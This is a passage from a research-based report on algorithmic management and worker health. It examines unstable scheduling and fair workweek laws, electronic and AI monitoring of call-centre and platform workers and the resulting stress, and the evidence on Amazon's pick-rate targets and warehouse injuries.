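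Schedules became slightly steadier. In weeks with the package, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes off the published time, compared with 46% in other weeks. Sales still rose by 3.3% and labour costs fell by 1.8%, according to *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, a summary by Equitable Growth, a think tank that helped fund the experiment. These figures come from the journal article by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) and cover every treatment store, however well it followed the package. They are a safer guide than the 7% rise in median sales in the 2018 report.

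In treatment stores, 75% of workers reported some input into which days they worked, compared with 66% in other stores. But in the quarter when the package was at its peak, they worked about 90 minutes less a week than staff in the other stores, although roughly half of part-timers wanted more hours. An employer that stabilises its rotas should check that it isn't also cutting people's pay by reducing their hours.

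### What predictable-scheduling laws changed

San Francisco introduced the first US "fair workweek" law in 2015, and eight other municipalities and the state of Oregon have followed. Most of these laws require 14 days' notice, make employers pay for later changes and let workers refuse an opening shift the morning after a closing one. They mainly cover shops and restaurants, though Chicago, Evanston and Berkeley include warehouses. A looser 2019 EU directive lets people with mostly unpredictable hours refuse work that comes without reasonable notice.

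Seattle's law would remove most of the store's reason to change the part-timer's week. Cancelling Wednesday saves $96 in wages, but the store would owe her $48 for the lost hours and $16 for each of the two shifts it moved. Extra pay for Saturday's early start would take some or all of the remaining $16 in savings. She would also get $32 for keeping Thursday free.

Evaluations of these laws mostly compare how schedules changed for covered workers and for similar workers elsewhere. Schneider and Harknett's 2026 review includes these results:

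| Law | Effect on schedules | Effect on hours or jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Two weeks' notice up 11 points; cancelled shifts down 7; clopenings down 6 | Not measured |
| Los Angeles, retail | Two weeks' notice up 18 points; on-call work down 22; clopenings down 32; no fall in changed shift times | Not measured |
| Five laws combined | Two weeks' notice up 13 points; changed shift times down 7; clopenings down 8; no significant effect on cancellations or on-call work | No significant change in usual hours |
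| New York City, fast food | Not measured | No effect found on employment |
| Oregon | Not measured | No overall effect found, but some signs of gains for men and losses for women |

The most reliable of the schedule results is the combined estimate from *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), which used data on 87,123 workers. The Los Angeles figures are larger but less precise because the survey reached few workers covered by the law.

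Only two evaluations looked at well-being. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, compared 1,942 survey responses from Seattle with 15,747 from similar cities, according to a summary by Equitable Growth. They estimated that the law raised the share of workers who slept well by 11 percentage points and cut the share in material hardship by 10 points, but they found no significant effect on psychological distress.

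The sleep estimate looks high. Only 11 in every 100 workers gained two weeks' notice, so for the estimate to be right, nearly all of those 11 would have had to start sleeping well, unless the law's other provisions also helped. Harknett and colleagues had little data from before the law, so they could not check whether Seattle was already improving faster than other cities. Still, Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022), in *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, found less sleep difficulty in a small sample of working parents.

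The lack of an effect on distress is harder to reconcile with the 2018 survey. Schedules may matter less for distress than the survey suggests, or Seattle's law may have changed too few of them for an effect to show.

Critics of these laws fear that managers will avoid the penalties by scheduling fewer hours from the start. One study in the review, by Yelowitz, found a 9-point rise in part-time work, but it could not identify precisely which workers the laws covered. Most of the other evidence shows no overall loss. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* (2025) reports that Sojourner and Pickens found the law in New York did not hurt fast-food employment. One possible reason is that managers who schedule too few people may have to pay extra to add hours later. The Oregon result still raises a concern about fairness, because managers may favour people they think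 can work at any time.

Many employers do not comply with fair workweek laws. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers in Seattle, Chicago and New York for *How are Municipal Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground*. According to Equitable Growth, Seattle was the only city where covered workers were significantly more likely than others to get two weeks' notice of their schedules. Almost half of the covered workers there still reported getting less.

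A rota can be erratic even if the employer publishes it two weeks ahead. In a 2023 working paper on three retail chains, Kwon and Raman found that workers got their rotas earlier, but their days and start times were no more consistent.

### When scheduling software helps

Eurofound found that automated scheduling slightly eased strain in already strained jobs. This is plausible if some programs schedule around people's availability better than a supervisor who gives favourites the best shifts. The survey does not show whether this was the reason.

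Workers value control over their time. Schneider and Harknett's 2018 study cites an experiment in which people were willing to give up about 20% of their pay for a more predictable schedule. It also cites workplace trials, mostly with white-collar staff, in which more control over working time reduced stress and improved sleep.

Self-scheduling software can provide some of that control. At Gap, 62% of part-timers with access to the shift-swapping app used it to offer or pick up a shift. Colleagues took 72% of shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than a day ahead. The app therefore worked best when people got their rota early, and was less help in same-day emergencies such as a child falling ill.

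### The records that reveal the hazard

Most employers that use scheduling software already have the data they need to assess it. The last column is based on the part-timer's week, assuming she earned $384, $288, $352 and $240 over four weeks.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the part-timer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time between the last change to a shift and its planned start | Less than a day for Wednesday |
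| Changes per week | Shifts the employer cancelled, added, moved or shortened after publishing the rota | 3 |
| Rest | Hours between the end of one shift and the start of the next | 9 on Friday night; EU law generally requires 11 |
| Unpaid on-call time | Hours kept free without work or pay | 4 |
| Variation in pay | Highest week minus lowest week, divided by the highest | 37.5% |

Schneider and Harknett used the last formula for hours instead of pay and found an average of 32% in 2018.

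The employer has to keep the first published rota, because a system that stores only the final version loses the record of changes. The employer should also record who asked for each change. A shift that a worker swapped to attend a wedding is a sign that workers have some control over their hours, while one that a manager moved is a possible hazard. Williams and colleagues compared published rotas with hours worked and could not tell these two kinds of change apart.

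Surveys alone may miss some of the instability. About 70% of Gap staff said they generally worked the same days each week, but their rotas had exactly the same days in only about three weeks out of 13. Average hours across a store can also hide these swings. In one Gap store, the average hours of 21 part-timers stayed fairly steady over six months, while individual workers' hours varied widely from week to week.

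## Digital monitoring and stress

Monitoring software records what people do at work. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s as "electronic performance monitoring", so the evidence goes back further than it does for most other parts of algorithmic management. On average, monitored workers report slightly more stress, and most evidence shows little or no gain in output. Researchers know much less about which kinds of monitoring cause harm.

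### From a recorded call to a warning

A hypothetical woman handles insurance calls from her spare room. The phone system logs the length of each call, how long she keeps callers on hold and how long she spends on notes afterwards. Her laptop takes screenshots, counts keystrokes and marks her as idle after five minutes without typing. An AI program transcribes every call and checks whether she confirmed the caller's identity and offered an upgrade. If she repaired boilers for the same company, a phone or van would also record her location. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), a case study of this kind of software, also covers emotion scoring, which EU law now forbids at work when it relies on the voice.

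The employer then decides how to turn the records into a score. Suppose it uses this formula:

$$S = 0.4Q + 0.3H + 0.3A$$

Here *Q* is the AI program's mark for call quality, *H* is a mark for keeping calls short and *A* is the percentage of the shift in which she is available. On a normal day she gets 90, 90 and 95, for a score of 91.5. On Tuesday a caller whose husband has just died keeps her on the line for 25 minutes, and she takes a while to collect herself afterwards. *H* drops to 60 and *A* to 85, so her score falls to 79.5. This is below the employer's warning level of 80, so her team leader gets an alert and she loses her early pick of next month's shifts.

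Every record in this example is accurate, but the score is unfair because the formula doesn't account for why the call took so long.

### How monitoring might cause stress

Fear of evaluation is the most obvious explanation, and it can affect people who work hard. Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023), in *Contested Transparency*, present an economic model in which a worker's effort makes good results likelier but never certain. The worker's chance of dismissal in a given period is

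$$P = (1 - \pi)\mu$$

where *π* is the chance of a good result and *μ* is the chance that the employer observes how the person worked. If results are good 80% of the time and the employer observes 30% of the work, the chance of dismissal is 6%. If software raises observation to 60%, the chance doubles to 12%, even though the worker tries exactly as hard as before. Real employers rarely dismiss people over one bad result, but the model shows how monitoring can make a job less secure for someone who has done nothing wrong.

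Monitoring may also reduce autonomy. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) argue that this loss of autonomy leads to job strain in Karasek's sense when monitoring also adds pressure to perform. They also note that simple, repetitive tasks are the easiest to monitor, so some of the lost autonomy may come from how the employer designed the job.

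Monitoring may also cause stress through what people do to protect their scores. If the call handler reads a long policy document, her laptop records her as idle, so she has a reason to tap a key every few minutes, which takes attention and produces nothing. She also has a reason to skip the short pauses between calls, which help her recover but lower her availability mark. Burdin and colleagues cite research in which monitoring led workers to hide what they were doing. The evidence on pauses is less direct, because the AIM-WORK survey linked algorithmic management in general, not monitoring alone, to less ability to take breaks.

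### What two meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues covers 70 samples from 63 studies. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.

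| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues: samples and correlation (95% confidence interval) | Siegel and colleagues: samples and correlation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 21 samples; 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 34 samples; 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | 11 samples; −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | 16 samples; −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 37 samples; 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 32 samples; −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
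| Harmful behaviour, such as deliberate slacking | Not reported separately | 11 samples; 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Ravid and colleagues found a small positive link (0.11) between monitoring and core task performance. In the larger version they published in 2023, they no longer found evidence that monitoring improves performance.

These are small correlations. To see what 0.11 means for stress, imagine equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers whose stress scores follow a bell curve. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

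$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.11}{\sqrt{1 - 0.11^2}} \approx 0.22$$

About 54% of the monitored workers would then have above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others.

Results varied widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave people feedback, which would mean 61% against 39% in the same imaginary workforce. They found no clear link when it gave no feedback. Job satisfaction was also lowest where the system gave feedback. Performance targets were also linked to lower satisfaction, but not clearly to stress.

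Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Laboratory tasks may be too short and harmless to cause stress. In one study, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box, and nobody's job depended on the result. But nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments and most field studies were not, so some of the stress in the field could come from the kinds of jobs employers choose to monitor.

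Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. Monitoring is more invasive when it tracks private messages or bodily data, or follows individuals instead of groups. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) linked close monitoring by camera, data entry, chat and phone recording to lower job satisfaction among 190 student workers.

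Stress seemed to rise whatever the features of the monitoring, and Ravid and colleagues suggest that monitoring of any kind may be enough to raise it. Their data do not quite support this, because none of the studies of monitoring for workers' development measured stress, and the confidence interval for administrative or safety monitoring (−0.04 to 0.37) included zero. An employer can reasonably expect openness about monitoring to improve attitudes, but should not assume that it will also reduce stress.

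Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about software that assesses every call with AI. A newer survey, reported in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025), found similar results for factory and maintenance work. It asked 391 workers at 29 German firms about 15 monitoring practices, such as recording how fast they work. A firm's average exhaustion score was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional practice its workers reported on average. Monitoring had no clear link with job satisfaction or engagement. Because the survey covered only 29 firms and questioned workers once, the difference in exhaustion may simply reflect harder jobs at the most heavily monitored firms.

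### Does it matter whether a person or an algorithm is watching?

Schlund and Zitek ran four experiments on this question. In the first, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (2024), 107 people recalled one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. On a seven-point scale, they rated their autonomy at 2.81 under AI and 3.32 under a person, and they felt more desire to resist the AI.

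The next experiment put 157 students in video calls to think up ideas for a theme park. Half believed that an AI was monitoring them, and the other half believed that a research assistant was. After three minutes, every group got a message that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them produced an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for the others, and 31% of them criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the others.

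The comparison was not quite fair because the assistant spoke to the students while the "AI" sent text, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and identical written messages. The gap was smaller, but people monitored by the "AI" still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). Lower autonomy statistically accounted for their extra criticism but not for their weaker performance, so it is still unclear why they produced fewer ideas.

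Neither experiment used AI, only a video account named "AI Technology Feed," so people were reacting to what they believed was judging them, not to any flaw in the software. Schlund and Zitek think people expect an algorithm to ignore context and so feel they must restrict their behavior. They quote a student who tried to sit "like a mannequin" during software-monitored exams.

These experiments did not measure stress. The two theme-park experiments also had no unmonitored group, so they compare two kinds of monitoring without showing how either compares with no monitoring.

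*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) seems to point the opposite way. In its five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it, because they worried less about negative judgement. The most likely explanation is that the two teams studied different situations. Schlund and Zitek describe the earlier experiments as closer to personal development, where nobody else has to act on the data. A step counter is easy to accept for this reason, but less so once an insurer uses it to set premiums. Most monitored jobs are more like the insurer case, because somebody acts on the data.

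### AI scoring of calls and monitoring of online work

Call centre supervisors traditionally listened to a few of each worker's calls, but companies can now have AI score all of them. The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *AI mastery in customer care* that a largely automated process could be more than 90% accurate, compared with 70% to 80% for manual scoring, and could cut the cost of checking quality by more than half.

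Monitoring software can be more accurate than a supervisor and still make many more mistakes, because it scores more calls. Suppose a call handler takes 800 calls a month. A supervisor who scores five of them with 75% accuracy gets about one wrong, while software that scores all 800 with 90% accuracy gets 80 wrong. If the software's mistakes are random, most of them cancel out in a monthly average, which would probably be fairer to her than a verdict based on five calls. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go the same way, such as those caused by mishearing a regional accent. And if every failed call triggers an alert, she has to deal with the mistakes one at a time.

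A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Lloyd (2025) points out in *Digitalisation, Algorithmic Governance and the Limits of Workplace Democracy* that rankings in British call centres can conflict with workers' own idea of good work. For example, a call with a widow might lower a call handler's ranking even if it was their best work that week.

Direct evidence on how AI scoring affects health is scarce. In late 2025 the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *We introduced AI, and now we spend an extra hour after shifts* (2026). About 61% said their conditions had worsened after AI arrived, and average customer complaints rose from 8.6 to 10.1 a day. The survey covered AI in general, so a chatbot that annoys customers before they reach a human could produce the same answers even if AI scored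 no calls.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey of almost 4,000 people in 15 EU countries who find work through online platforms, from software developers to people who do small paid tasks. About 78% had their time tracked, 67% had their messages monitored, and 53% had screenshots taken or keystrokes logged. More than 40% were subject to warnings for substandard work, and between 20% and 27% used platforms that suspend or remove people immediately. More than half of the software developers faced the most intensive combination of monitoring, ranking, restricted choice of tasks and sanctions, so complex professional work offers little protection.

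Eurofound did not measure stress in this survey. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) comes closer, reporting a survey of 435 European online workers in three rounds. Monitoring lowered workers' trust and sense of fairness and raised privacy concerns, which in turn affected whether they complied, changed their behaviour or resisted. These effects were stronger when workers thought the system took their actions out of context. Low trust and unfair treatment are plausible sources of stress, but this study did not track workers' health.

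### Employers' reasons, and whether output rises

Employers have good reasons for some monitoring. A location device can help rescuers find someone after an accident. Records can expose fraud or protect a worker against a false complaint. EU rules also require investment firms to record calls about clients' orders, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that employers must have a system to measure daily working time. Supporters also argue that evaluating workers with data is fairer than relying on the impressions of a supervisor, who may favour friends.

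These reasons justify keeping particular records, but they don't justify every use of them. An investment firm must record the call, but no rule requires it to rank the person who took it. A device that locates people after an accident does not need to send their position to a supervisor all day.

Employers usually monitor workers mainly to raise output, but the evidence that monitoring does so is weak. Siegel and colleagues found no overall link between monitoring and performance, whether or not workers had targets. One explanation is that monitoring has effects that offset each other. In the model that Burdin and colleagues use, closer observation makes slacking riskier, but it also reduces trust and commitment, which makes effort feel more burdensome. The effect may also differ between workers. In a laboratory data entry task, highly skilled people typed more under monitoring, while less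 skilled people typed less.

Monitoring has succeeded in some cases, although its average effect is zero. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found that call quality was better when assessments were more frequent. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains used less fuel when they had to meet a target, and Burdin and colleagues cite studies in which monitoring reduced theft. Studies in the same literature also found gains that faded when managers could not invest in training, and negative reactions in complex work with several goals. Monitoring therefore seems most likely to work when the employer wants one clear, measurable result.

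The evidence on misconduct is also mixed. In the meta-analysis, monitored workers reported slightly more harmful behaviour than unmonitored workers. They may be retaliating against an employer that seems to distrust them, or employers may monitor more where misconduct is already a problem. Preventing theft is a reasonable justification for a camera in a stockroom, but not for counting keystrokes in the office.

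### Monitoring for feedback and for discipline

In theory, the same data should cause less stress when it helps people improve than when it can lead to their dismissal. Schlund and Zitek tested part of this idea in their fourth experiment, which asked 814 people to imagine selling by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. When the purpose was evaluation, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm (2.49 on a seven-point scale) than under a person (2.85). When the purpose was feedback for their own development, the difference between the algorithm (3.18) and a person (3.03) was not statistically significant. People told the purpose was feedback were also less likely to say they would quit.

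Studies of imaginary jobs cannot show how monitoring affects workers after six months, and the evidence from real workplaces is less encouraging. In the German survey, Siegel and colleagues found no sign that the link between monitoring and stress was weaker where workers thought the data served their development. In firms where more workers held this view, heavier monitoring was associated with lower job satisfaction. The researchers suggest that the purpose of monitoring may matter less in Germany because the law already protects workers' privacy.

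Workers who thought the data served to control them reported considerably more stress, with a correlation of 0.40 within firms. But one of the statements used to measure this belief was that data collection increases pressure over performance and time. That is close to asking about stress itself, so the figure is probably too high.

The finding that feedback was associated with more stress need not contradict the theory either, because "feedback" covers both a private summary that helps a worker plan her training and a red number on her screen during a call. The red number reminds her all day that her employer is judging her. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on autonomy, concludes that a developmental purpose can help when the feedback is informative and separate from automatic discipline.

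Keeping coaching data separate from evaluation is probably more important than labeling it "coaching". If a manager can open the coaching file at a disciplinary hearing, the call handler has good reason to treat coaching as evaluation. Separation is a sensible precaution, and the experiments suggest that it would preserve some autonomy, but nobody has shown that it removes the stress.

### What an assessor should ask

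The assessor should put these questions to managers and to the people they monitor, and compare the answers:

- What decision does each record serve, and could the employer make that decision with less data or with figures for a whole team? If nobody can name a decision, the employer should stop collecting the record.
- How often does the system record, score and alert? An assessor should check the logs for this, since a manager may describe as "weekly" a report that also sends live alerts.
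- Who can see the data? This includes colleagues, the temp agency, the client and the vendor, and whether workers can see their own records as soon as their manager can.
- What happens after one low score, and after several? The employer should be able to show how many of last year's warnings, lost shifts and dismissals began with the software.
- Can workers see the call or the minutes behind a score, explain them and get a mistake corrected before it costs them anything? The assessor should ask how many people challenged a score and how many succeeded. If nobody did, workers may not know that they can, or may be afraid to try.

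## Machine-set pace and physical injury

A pace set by software can injure people as well as stress them. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Amazon, because US senators obtained some of the company's internal research on injuries. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) is a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee under Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of the company. The staff interviewed 135 workers and received 285 documents from Amazon, only eight of which concerned its studies of speed and injury. Amazon rejects the report's conclusions.

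### How a rate target works

Amazon tracks the number of items a worker handles per hour (the "rate"), the seconds between one scan and the next ("takt time") and the time a worker is inactive without a reason the company accepts. Workers told the committee that Amazon expected up to 350 items an hour for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages. At 600 an hour, a person repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. In one case, a manager reviewed an employee's 48 minutes of inactivity, excused 14 for walking to and from the toilet, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

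These rates are far above the 110 picks an hour in the earlier warehouse example, partly because robots in many Amazon warehouses bring the shelves to workers who stay in one place.

A target can be fixed, such as 110 picks an hour, or relative to how fast colleagues work. Amazon's disciplinary system uses a relative target. Each week it compares people who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. In 2020, the system flagged them only if they also worked at about half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether this condition still applies. Amazon told the committee that it rarely dismisses people this way.

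A relative target can keep rising even if no manager raises it. Suppose the slowest 5% of a team get a warning each week. In a team of 20 pickers, that is one person. If the three slowest pick 200, 205 and 210 items an hour, the picker at 200 gets a warning in the first week and speeds up to 220. In the second week, the picker at 205 is last, although she works as fast as before. If she speeds up too, the picker at 210 is next, and someone will always be last however fast the team becomes. The threshold also rises when slow workers leave and falls when beginners join.

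In its reply to the report, Amazon says it bases expectations on what a site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority can do. This should prevent impossible targets, but a team's speed may already reflect fear of discipline, and a pace people can manage for a week may still hurt them over several years.

### From pace to injury

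A faster pace puts more load on the same joints. One worker told the committee they had to pull 60 to 100 containers an hour, each weighing up to 30 pounds. If every container weighed 30 pounds, the worker would move 1,800 pounds an hour at the slower pace and 3,000 at the faster one.

Targets also discourage rest, and several workers said they were afraid to use the toilet. Others said they could not meet the rate if they lifted the way the training videos showed, bending at the knees and stepping forward with each box.

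Fear of dismissal can make injuries worse by keeping people working at full speed when they are already in pain. One worker who returned to full duty after an injury took painkillers every few hours, and managers still spoke to her several times about her work rate.

The injuries fit this account. Most of those recorded in 2023 at a warehouse near St. Louis affected backs, knees, shoulders and wrists, and involved ordinary tasks such as lifting and handling packages. Amazon says more than half of its recordable injuries are strains and sprains from repetition, awkward postures or heavy lifting.

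### Project Elderwand's limit on picking

Around 2021, Amazon staff working on a study called Project Elderwand estimated that a worker's lower back can tolerate at most 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour. Pickers in robotic warehouses averaged 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

The project's report estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. But 19.1% is also exactly how much the limit would cut the average number of picks:

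$$\frac{2398 - 1940}{2398} \approx 19.1\%$$

The estimate therefore seems to assume that injury risk falls in proportion to picks. According to the same report, every extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer items would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%. Unless the two figures describe different kinds of injury, the 19.1% estimate is probably too optimistic.

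The project team proposed software that would stop giving people tasks and make them take a break if they worked too fast. Amazon says a pilot showed that this was ineffective. According to the committee, the project's report had warned that the planned trial would be too small to test the effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The trial therefore showed that this program failed to slow people down, but could not show whether picking fewer items would prevent injuries. Amazon could also have lowered the expected rate.

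Amazon says its algorithms ease physical strain by directing workers to store and pick items between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%.

### What Project Soteria found

Amazon began a study called Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why its injury rate early in the pandemic was 40% below 2019 levels. Analysts used more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. They examined 42 variables, including the weight people lifted and the warnings they received. Injury risk correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted.

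In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness and more than doubled after a second write-up or a final warning. Analysts suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause. But some of the injuries may have caused the write-ups, since a worker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a write-up and only later report the injury.

The analysts also found that each additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced an average full-time employee's likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. Rest may explain this, but people who take more time off also spend fewer hours at work, and people already in pain may have used up their allowance.

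The project team made several proposals over the next two years:

| Proposal | Evidence or purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pandemic pause on speed-related discipline | The pause appeared to have reduced injuries | Leadership rejected it |
| Offer more flexible time off, apparently starting at a few sites | The 15% finding | Leadership rejected it |
| Write up the slowest 3% instead of 5% | Fewer people would face discipline | Amazon adopted 3% in October 2020 but later returned to 5% |
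| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift | Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50% in a pilot at one warehouse | Amazon says it uses some job rotation; the committee found no evidence that it made this program permanent |
| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between robotic shelves | Fewer repetitions and short rests | Amazon dropped the pilot after a second team reviewed it |

The job rotation result is the most encouraging, although the pilot lasted only about three months at one warehouse, so a few injuries can make a large percentage difference. Pickers' average rate first fell from 300 to 260 items an hour but ended higher than it started.

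Amazon's leadership turned down the first two proposals in favour of measures that would not hurt productivity or on-time delivery, according to an internal report from August 2020. The team then calculated that pickers could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282 without more injuries, but only if Amazon filled every position, increased unpaid time off by more than 600% and issued far more write-ups. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that write-ups were linked to injuries.

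Amazon calls Soteria inaccurate and says the company never used it. The temporary change from 5% to 3% matched one of Soteria's recommendations, though that alone doesn't prove Soteria was the reason.

### Why a second Amazon team disagreed

In 2022, Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to review Soteria's work. Core AI disputed that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injuries. In its data, people who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be less skilled and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

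Faster workers can have fewer injuries even if speeding up is dangerous. Suppose Ana picks 300 items an hour and has a 4% risk of injury in a year, while Ben, who is new, picks 200 and has a 6% risk. Comparing them makes speed look protective. If a higher target then makes both work 10% faster and raises each person's risk by one percentage point, Ana is still faster and safer than Ben. An employer deciding whether to raise a target needs to know how the same person's risk changes when they speed up.

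Core AI could not test this because its data did not follow individuals over time. It also had no data on expected rates, and it acknowledged that some people may have been slow because they were already injured. It reviewed only the proposal to slow the robots, not the ones on discipline or time off. Still, Core AI economist Austin Nichols raised a fair concern when he testified that Soteria had failed to control for other factors that could explain its results. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Amazon has not released the data behind either analysis.

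A third internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team in 2022, compared injury and productivity figures from January 2017 to April 2022. The correlation was strong at one common type of robotic warehouse but weak or absent in several other parts of the business, and the team could not explain the difference. An Amazon witness criticised the study for ignoring factors such as how long people had worked there. The mixed results suggest that an employer should study the link between pace and injury separately for each type of job.

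Amazon argues more broadly that its deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its injury rate fell. But the company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting steps from the supply chain, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery speed is weak evidence of what happens when a picker has to work faster.

### What the pandemic pause can and cannot show

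Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020 and suspended speed-related write-ups about two weeks later. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until 1 May. Injuries fell sharply within weeks in the same buildings, so the usual injury rate was not fixed.

The evidence from the pause does not show which change was responsible. The pandemic also altered what customers ordered, who came to work and how close together people stood. Some injured workers may have avoided the first-aid room. Because Amazon changed its policies across the network at about the same time, the analysts had no warehouses still under the old policies for comparison. Workers may also still have feared discipline, because managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety during the pause.

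Amazon's annual injury rate rose from 6.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2020 to 7.9 in 2021, after speed-related discipline had returned. The rise is consistent with the pause in discipline having reduced injuries, but the end of other pandemic measures could also explain it. Amazon could have learned much more by restoring discipline at some randomly chosen warehouses a few months before the others, as Gap did when it tested its scheduling changes in some stores first.

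### The rulings in Amazon's favour

Washington State's safety regulator, the Department of Labor & Industries, cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 over unsafe working conditions. It classified the last violation as wilful because similar citations at three other sites had already made the company aware of the hazards (*Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*). Amazon appealed against all four citations.

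In July 2024, Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled for Amazon. According to the company's account in Claims Journal (2024), he found too little evidence that the pace of work was hazardous. Washington's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals upheld the decision that October. The regulator then planned to take the case to superior court, which could retry it, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

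The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard weeks of testimony from employees, ergonomists and other experts, including criticism of Soteria. The Senate staff relied heavily on workers who chose to come forward, and their accounts can't show how common a problem is. But a regulator's failure to prove that particular workplaces were hazardous doesn't show that their pace was safe, and it is even weaker evidence about Amazon's other sites. The Bend Bulletin describes the board's order more strongly, as a ruling that Amazon had not put workers at increased risk.

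Amazon settled a separate group of federal ergonomics cases in December 2024, without a court deciding whether the pace at the warehouses involved was dangerous. It agreed to pay $145,000 and take ergonomic measures across its US sites, and OSHA, the federal safety agency, withdrew all but one of the ten citations.

### Comparing injury rates

US employers calculate the recordable injury rate from injuries that need more than first aid:

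$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

An injury rate per 100 full-time equivalents is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, which equals 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. *Failure to Deliver*, a May 2025 report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, used Amazon's OSHA filings to count 39,062 recordable injuries and illnesses in 2024, or 6.0 per 100 full-time equivalents. Dividing by the average number of employees instead gives a lower rate, 4.8 per 100, because many people worked less than a full year of full-time hours.

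The choice of comparison matters just as much:

| Source and year | Amazon sites included | Amazon's rate | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Organizing Center, 2024 | Warehouses, logistics and delivery | 6.0 | No matching figure |
| Strategic Organizing Center, 2024 | General warehouses only | 6.2 | 3.7 at non-Amazon warehouses |
| Amazon, 2023 | Courier and express delivery | 6.3 | 9.7 across the industry, including Amazon |

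Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses' injury rate with the government average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 in the figures available in early 2025. The average for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8. Amazon argues that this comparison is fair because the buildings it compares average 1,400 employees.

However, the Strategic Organizing Center calculates that Amazon accounted for 79% of employment in warehouses of that size in 2024, so the average Amazon compares itself with largely reflects its own injury rate. If Amazon had a rate of 6 and all other large warehouses had a rate of 3, the combined average would be about 5.4, and Amazon would appear only 12% worse than average despite having twice the rate of the others. The comparison with non-Amazon warehouses avoids this problem but ignores differences in size and type of work.

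Both sides also choose convenient starting years. The unions report a fall of only 10% between 2020 and 2024, but 2020 included the unusually safe pandemic months. Amazon reports a 28% fall between 2019 and 2023, and a 75% fall in injuries that cause people to miss work.

That last figure does not mean that serious injuries fell by three quarters. From 2020 to 2024, the rate of lost-time injuries fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, while the rate of injuries that put people on lighter or restricted duties rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from giving injured people different work, which can be good for them, instead of sending them home.

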